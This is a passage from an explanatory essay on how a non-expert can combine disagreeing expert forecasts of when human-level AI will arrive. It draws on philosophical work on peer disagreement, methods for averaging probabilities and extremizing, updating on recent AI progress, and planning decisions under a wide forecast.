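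The substitutes give conflicting results. Epoch AI compared survey respondents who expected human-level AI by 2030 with those who expected it later, and found that the two groups had predicted AI's progress in 2025 about equally well. The group with later dates did slightly better, but the difference was not statistically significant. Todd looked at a longer period and found that the people who expected the fastest progress had come closest. He ranks *AI 2027*, a scenario that many readers considered extreme when it came out, among the most accurate forecasts, and cites an estimate that events have moved 70% to 90% as quickly as it described. In the scenario, the largest AI company was earning $38 billion a year by September 2026, but Anthropic was actually earning around $65 billion by then.

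A reader can tell only a little about which experts are right, which justifies giving some more weight than others but not ignoring any. If three experts give HLMI a 4%, 30% and 75% chance of arriving within 20 years, weighting them equally produces an average of 36%. A reader who was impressed by the record of people who expect fast progress, and counted the third expert twice, would get 46%. This is noticeably higher, but still far below the 75% she would get by trusting the third expert alone.

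### Evidence that only some experts have

Researchers at frontier companies work with models that outsiders haven't seen, and they may know months before outsiders do that some obstacle has been overcome. The premise that no group has evidence the others lack is therefore false if taken literally.

Access to unreleased models probably helps most with forecasts of the next year or two. Someone who has used one knows more about what AI will do when that model comes out, but has no similar advantage in predicting whether robots will be cheap in 2040 or how long it will take to find a missing idea. Private evidence also doesn't seem to settle when HLMI will arrive, since RAND's researchers found that people who work together and look at the same data often disagree.

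Other groups know things that company staff may not. A roboticist knows how slowly machines have learned to handle unfamiliar objects, and a chip engineer knows how long it takes to build a factory. Experts with different evidence can all be worth listening to, which is a reason to pool their forecasts and also affects how to pool them.

### What one expert should do about another

Philosophers have written mostly about disagreement between two equally capable people who have studied the same evidence and reached opposite conclusions, which is different from the situation of a reader comparing experts. Philosophers with conciliatory views think each person should move towards the other's conclusion, while those with steadfast views think at least one of them may reasonably keep their own.

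*Reflection and Disagreement* (Elga, 2006) defends a conciliatory position called the equal weight view. In one example, two friends who are equally good at judging horse races watch a close finish. One becomes confident that Horse A won, and the other that Horse B did. Elga argues, drawing on the philosopher David Christensen, that each should now think the two of them are equally likely to be right.

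Suppose instead that one friend could reasonably be 70% confident in her own judgement whenever they disagreed. After a hundred disagreements, she would expect to have been right about 70 times and would conclude, without checking a single result, that she was much the better judge. Since comparing their judgements can't show who is the better judge, Elga concludes that she should not have favoured her own.

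The view doesn't require people to take every answer seriously. In Christensen's example, two friends divide a modest restaurant bill, and one gets $28 each while the other gets $280. The first friend can reasonably think the second has made a mistake. Under Elga's rule, you judge how likely you are to be right by what you would have expected before working through the problem, given the circumstances of the disagreement. Here those circumstances include your friend's answer striking you as absurd, and most people would expect to be right in a case like that.

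Critics object that the equal weight view would make people give up nearly all their opinions on controversial subjects. Elga replies that people rarely regard their opponents on such subjects as equals. In his example, Ann and Beth disagree about abortion, and also about whether humans have souls and what rights people have. Ann already thinks Beth gets these related questions wrong, so she has no neutral basis for rating Beth as equally likely to be right about abortion.

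AI researchers are often in Ann's position. A researcher who thinks current methods will reach HLMI and one who thinks they won't probably also disagree about what today's systems understand and what benchmarks measure. Each can judge the other unreliable on all of these questions, so even under a conciliatory view, both could reasonably go on disagreeing indefinitely.

In *Peer disagreement and higher‐order evidence*, Kelly (2010) rejects the equal weight view because it ignores what the evidence supports. He proposes the Total Evidence View, under which what we should believe depends on both the original evidence and what people have concluded from it. Suppose you give a hypothesis a 20% chance, I give it 80%, and our shared evidence supports 20%. Under the equal weight view, we should both move to 50%. Kelly finds it implausible that we should move equally far when you read the evidence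 correctly and I didn't.

He also describes two people who assign a hypothesis probabilities of 70% and 90% when their evidence supports only 30%. On the equal weight view, it is reasonable for them to split the difference and settle on 80%, which means that two people who were both mistaken would gain a justified belief just by meeting.

But Kelly thinks other people's opinions still count for something. He imagines a mathematician who proves a famous conjecture and shows the proof to several colleagues, each of whom independently declares it unsound. Kelly says she should then be less confident than before, even though her proof is correct.

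### Why a reader is in a different position

Elga and Kelly disagree about how someone who has studied the evidence and formed an opinion should respond to opposing views. Most readers have done neither, so they have no date of their own to defend. They also can't tell which expert has read the evidence correctly, so they can't give that expert extra weight.

Kelly imagines a third party who can't see the evidence and knows only that one well-informed person gives a hypothesis a 20% chance and an equally well-informed person gives it 80%. He says that 50% is at least as reasonable as any other answer for her. The conciliatory and steadfast sides therefore agree on the case that matters most to readers.

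A reader also lacks Ann's excuse for discounting her opponents. Ann judges Beth against her own worked-out position on many related questions, but someone who has read a few articles about AI has no comparable position on neural networks, chip supply and robotics. If the reader sides with the researchers who expect HLMI by 2030 and dismisses everyone else as mistaken, she is like the friend at the racetrack who treats each disagreement as a point in her own favour.

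Some readers do know part of the evidence. A programmer who uses AI systems every day has seen what they can do, and Kelly's argument gives her a reason not to ignore it. She can use Elga's test to check how much weight to give it. She sets aside her own reasoning about HLMI and asks who she would expect to be right if she and a typical AI researcher disagreed. Unless she has an unusual background, she would probably pick the researcher, so her own impression should move her forecast only a little.

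The third premise still holds, because an expert may have a good reason to be confident, but the reader doesn't learn that reason from hearing the expert's predicted date. Kelly's example of the two people who talk themselves into 80% does show a limit of pooling, though. If most researchers have misread the evidence in the same way, a reader who reasonably follows the pooled estimate will also be wrong.

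### Noise and rival accounts

The premises support a wide forecast, but whether it should be exactly as wide as the experts' pooled forecast depends on why they disagree.

In one of Kelly's examples, two equally reliable thermometers read 68 and 72 degrees. If the difference comes from random error, 70 is a sensible estimate, and the average of a hundred such thermometers would be very accurate even though their readings vary. But if one doctor diagnoses an infection that will clear up in a week and another diagnoses a chronic illness that will last ten years, the average is about five years, which neither doctor believes. The patient should prepare for both possibilities and find out which diagnosis is right.

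Both kinds of difference affect the answers about HLMI. A researcher who typed "20 years" in a hurry might have typed "30 years" a week later, and this sort of noise should largely average out if it is independent across researchers. Researchers also disagree about whether AI needs a breakthrough, and the reader's forecast should keep these rival accounts of how AI will develop as separate possibilities.

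In the earlier example, three researchers all expect ten years of engineering but disagree about whether an idea is still missing and how soon someone will find it. A reader who gives each account a one-third chance of being right would put the probability of HLMI within 15 years at 44%, the average of the researchers' 100%, 23% and 10%. If she instead averaged their median waits of 10, 24 and 44 years and expected HLMI in 26 years, give or take a few, she would almost rule it out within 15.

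The standard deviations calculated earlier from the 2023 answers show roughly how much this matters. They were 0.90 within a typical respondent's forecast and 0.95 between respondents, on a logarithmic scale. The next table keeps the median wait at 20 years and varies how much of the variance between respondents the reader treats as real. The last row adds an invented allowance for mistakes that all the experts share, with a standard deviation of 0.5 on the same scale.

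| Disagreement kept | Middle half of the reader's forecast | Chance of HLMI within 5 years | Chance within 10 years |
|---|---|---|---|
| None | 11 to 37 years | 6% | 22% |
| Half | 9 to 43 years | 11% | 27% |
| 70% | 9 to 45 years | 12% | 28% |
| All | 8 to 48 years | 14% | 30% |
| All, plus shared mistakes | 8 to 51 years | 16% | 31% |

A reader should treat some of the disagreement as noise, since the survey took about 16 minutes and some respondents gave impossible answers. But researchers also plainly hold different accounts of what AI still needs. Treating all of the disagreement as noise would leave the reader with one typical researcher's uncertainty, and would cut the chance of HLMI within five years by more than half.

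No one has measured how much of the disagreement is noise, but the middle rows show that the forecast covers decades whether the reader keeps half of the disagreement or all of it. Noise is a reason to narrow the forecast, but the experts may also share mistakes that don't show up in the spread, and that possibility offsets at least part of the narrowing. A forecast about as wide as the pool is therefore a reasonable rule of thumb.

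### Combining three forecasts

The same issues arise when a reader wants one probability for one period. In Adamczewski's tables, the answers for the probability of HLMI within 20 years had a 15th percentile of 4%, a median of 30% and an 85th percentile of 75%. Suppose a reader hears these three forecasts from three experts she trusts equally.

The simplest method is to average the probabilities, which gives (4 + 30 + 75)/3, or 36%. This is close to 34.7%, the mean of all the answers to that question.

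Another method is to average the log-odds, ln(*p*/(1 − *p*)), which is the same as taking the geometric mean of the odds. The three log-odds are −3.18, −0.85 and 1.10, and their average is −0.98, which converts back to a probability of 27%. The result is lower because, on this scale, 4% is much further from even odds than 75% is.

A reader who thinks the experts relied on different evidence might multiply the average log-odds by a number greater than one, which forecasters call extremizing. With a multiplier of 1.5, the average becomes −1.46, and the forecast falls to 19%.

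A forecaster is calibrated if the events she gives a 70% chance happen 70% of the time, and likewise for every other probability. The case for extremizing comes from Ranjan and Gneiting's result that an average of different calibrated forecasts is underconfident.

A short calculation shows why. Let *Y* be 1 if an event happens and 0 if it doesn't, and let *pᵢ* be forecaster *i*'s probability. Over many events, calibration implies that

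Cov(*Y*, *pᵢ*) = Var(*pᵢ*).

In other words, when a calibrated forecaster's probability rises by ten points, the event becomes ten points more frequent. For the average forecast *p̄*, the covariance with *Y* is the average of the individual variances. But unless all the forecasters always agree, the variance of *p̄* is smaller than that, because averaging cancels some of their movements. The slope of the line that best predicts outcomes from the average is therefore

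Cov(*Y*, *p̄*) / Var(*p̄*) > 1.

When the average forecast rises by ten points, the event becomes more than ten points more frequent, so the average should have risen further.

For two calibrated forecasters whose probabilities have equal variance and correlation *r*, the slope is 2/(1 + *r*). If they share almost all their evidence and *r* is 0.9, the slope is 1.05 and little correction is needed. If *r* is 0.2, the slope is 1.67. If AI researchers are calibrated, they are probably closer to the first case.

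The experts may well be poorly calibrated. If they are overconfident, their probabilities are too close to 0% or 100%, and correcting this moves the forecast towards 50%. If each expert's log-odds were 1.5 times too large, dividing the average log-odds by 1.5 would raise the forecast from 27% to 34%. If the experts were also working from different evidence that justified multiplying the average by 1.5, the two corrections would cancel and leave the forecast at 27%.

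Some of the 2023 answers look overconfident. At least 15% of the respondents who got the fixed-years question gave HLMI a 0% chance of arriving within ten years. Some may have rounded down from 1% or 2%, but nobody has evidence that could justify a literal zero.

Whether extremizing raises or lowers a forecast also depends on what the experts would have said before they looked at any evidence. Multiplying log-odds pushes a forecast away from 50%, which makes sense if they would all have said 50%. Suppose they would have said 10%, because ambitious technologies usually take longer than 20 years. An average of 27% then means that the evidence has made them more confident in HLMI, and if each expert saw different evidence, the combined forecast should rise. The log-odds of 10% are −2.20, and the experts' average is 1.22 above that. Multiplying the difference by 1.5 raises the combined log-odds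 to −0.36, or 41%.

The same three forecasts can yield 19%, 27%, 34%, 36% or 41%, depending on the assumptions. A reader has no good way to choose a multiplier without a record of how similar forecasts have turned out. The plain average is a sensible choice for rival accounts because it treats each as equally likely to be right.

### One probability or a range

A reader might prefer to answer "between 20% and 40%", since reasonable ways of combining the forecasts give different results. A range also fits Kelly's doubt that a body of evidence always supports exactly one degree of confidence. He thinks two people with the same evidence can sometimes both be reasonable when one is slightly more confident than the other.

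A range of forecasts can also show, as an average cannot, when a reader has more to gain from waiting for evidence or paying for research that would settle the dispute. If three experts all say 36%, their average is the same as for the experts who say 4%, 30% and 75%, and a reader making a single bet on HLMI within 20 years should stake the same amount in both cases. But learning which expert is right would change nothing in the first group, while in the second it could move the forecast down to 4% or up to 75%.

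But a range doesn't always settle a decision. A reader who puts the chance of HLMI within 20 years at 20% to 40% can justify a precaution that is worth taking whenever the chance exceeds 10%, but can't tell whether to take one that is worth taking only above 30%. The full span of the experts' opinions, from 4% to 75%, would leave almost every interesting decision open.

A reader who holds a range of probabilities still needs a rule for choosing within it when they have to act, and will then behave much like someone with a single probability. Ranges are most useful as a check. A reader can decide using one probability, then see whether any other reasonable probability would reverse the decision.

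### Evidence from after December 2024

A reader in late 2026 knows things that the respondents to the latest survey didn't. Elga describes a similar case, in which someone who normally accepts a weather forecaster's probabilities has been secretly seeding the clouds. The forecaster, who doesn't know this, gives rain a 5% chance. Instead of accepting that number, the cloud seeder should ask what she would say if she knew about the seeding.

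The December 2024 respondents would probably give earlier dates for HLMI if they had seen the AI systems of 2025 and 2026. According to Todd, superforecasters expected OpenAI and Anthropic to have a combined annualised revenue of $90 billion by the end of 2026, but the two companies had passed $100 billion by July. In September, AI apparently solved a Millennium Prize Problem, decades before the survey's median date for such a result, and by October it had reportedly solved hundreds of other open problems in mathematics.

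How far the mathematical results should move a reader depends on which accounts of AI they support. Suppose the experts who gave HLMI a 4%, 30% and 75% chance would have given those results a 5%, 10% and 20% chance, respectively, of happening by now. A reader who started with equal weights should multiply each expert's weight by the probability that expert gave the results, then rescale the weights to add up to 100%. The new weights are 14%, 29% and 57%, and the weighted average chance of HLMI rises from 36% to 52%, even if no expert changes their own forecast.

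Results that surprise nearly everyone are weaker evidence of who is right than results that surprise only one side. If all three had thought these results equally unlikely, the weights wouldn't move. That could be the case here, since Todd, who had argued in early 2025 that there was a significant chance of AGI by 2030, gave AI only a 7% chance of solving such a problem by the end of 2027.

Wilson (2010), in *Disagreement, equal weight and commutativity*, points out that in Elga's framework the result can also depend on whether a reader gives people equal weight before or after taking in other evidence. In the example, a reader who waited for the mathematical news and only then gave the experts equal weight would still be at 36%. She would have ignored that one expert had predicted the news better than the others.

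Forecasters who expect human-level AI soon and those who expect it later predicted AI's progress in 2025 about equally well, so another year of rising test scores might not change how much weight a reader should give each group. *Artificial General Intelligence Forecasting and Scenario Analysis* suggests two developments that would tell a reader more: AI systems completing software projects of several weeks on their own, and AI automating more than half of AI research. If either happened, people who expect a long wait would have to revise their assumptions.

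Each year that passes without HLMI is weak evidence for later dates. The December 2024 forecast gave HLMI even odds of arriving within 18 years, and nearly two of those years have passed without it. If the forecast's spread, relative to its median, matched that of the 2023 answers, it gave HLMI about a 4% chance of arriving in those two years. Ruling that out moves the median about a year later. This shift is small compared with the one a reader might reasonably make because of recent progress, but it grows every year that HLMI doesn't arrive.

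### Two mistaken conclusions

Expert disagreement about HLMI is not evidence for late dates in particular, though people sometimes conclude from it that HLMI can't be close. If experts are divided between 2030 and 2100, 2030 is still one of the possibilities. As the table of forecast widths shows, widening the forecast to reflect the disagreement, while keeping the same median, raises the chance of HLMI within five years from 6% to 14%. It also raises the chance of a very long wait.

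This mistake may come from settings where one side has the burden of proof. A court, for example, acquits a defendant if the experts can't agree that the evidence shows guilt. Forecasting has no such default, so a reader who acts as though HLMI won't arrive by 2035 is also relying on a forecast.

The pooled forecast is wide, but it gives some dates much more probability than others, so it would also be a mistake to conclude that nobody knows anything and every date is equally likely. In the 2023 averaged curve, 30% of the probability fell in the 16 years from 2031 to 2047, and another 30% fell in the 63 years from 2047 to 2110. An average year in the earlier period was therefore about four times as likely as one in the later period.

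Treating every date as equally likely doesn't produce a forecast until someone chooses the range of dates. If the range runs from 2027 to 2127, the chance of HLMI within ten years is 10%, but if it runs to 3027, the chance is 1%. A person who claims to know nothing would still have to choose an end date, and that choice would determine the forecast. The experts' answers may be poor evidence, but they are a better basis for a forecast than an arbitrary end date.

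### Acting without agreement

RAND's researchers point out that defence planners decide how they would respond to various crises while still debating how likely those crises are. The researchers recommend treating AGI forecasts the same way, as a source of scenarios to prepare for. They also note that two people who accept the same forecast may choose differently because they have different aims, budgets and attitudes to risk.

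Many such choices depend on the chance that HLMI comes early, and the median date is a poor guide to that chance. Suppose a government could spend $10 million now on an emergency system for paying people who lose their jobs. If HLMI arrives within five years, the system will prevent $100 million in losses. If HLMI takes longer, the government will have time to build something better, and the $10 million will have been wasted. The system is worth building if the chance of HLMI within five years is above 10%.

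An official who adopts one typical researcher's forecast, with a median of 20 years and a 6% chance of HLMI within five, would expect the plan to save $6 million and would reject it. A second official, whose forecast has the same median but reflects the full disagreement among experts, would put the chance of HLMI within five years at 14%, expect to save $14 million, and approve the plan. A third, whose forecast is as wide as the second's but has a median of 25 years, would put that chance at about 11% and also approve the plan, even though her median is five years later than the first official's.
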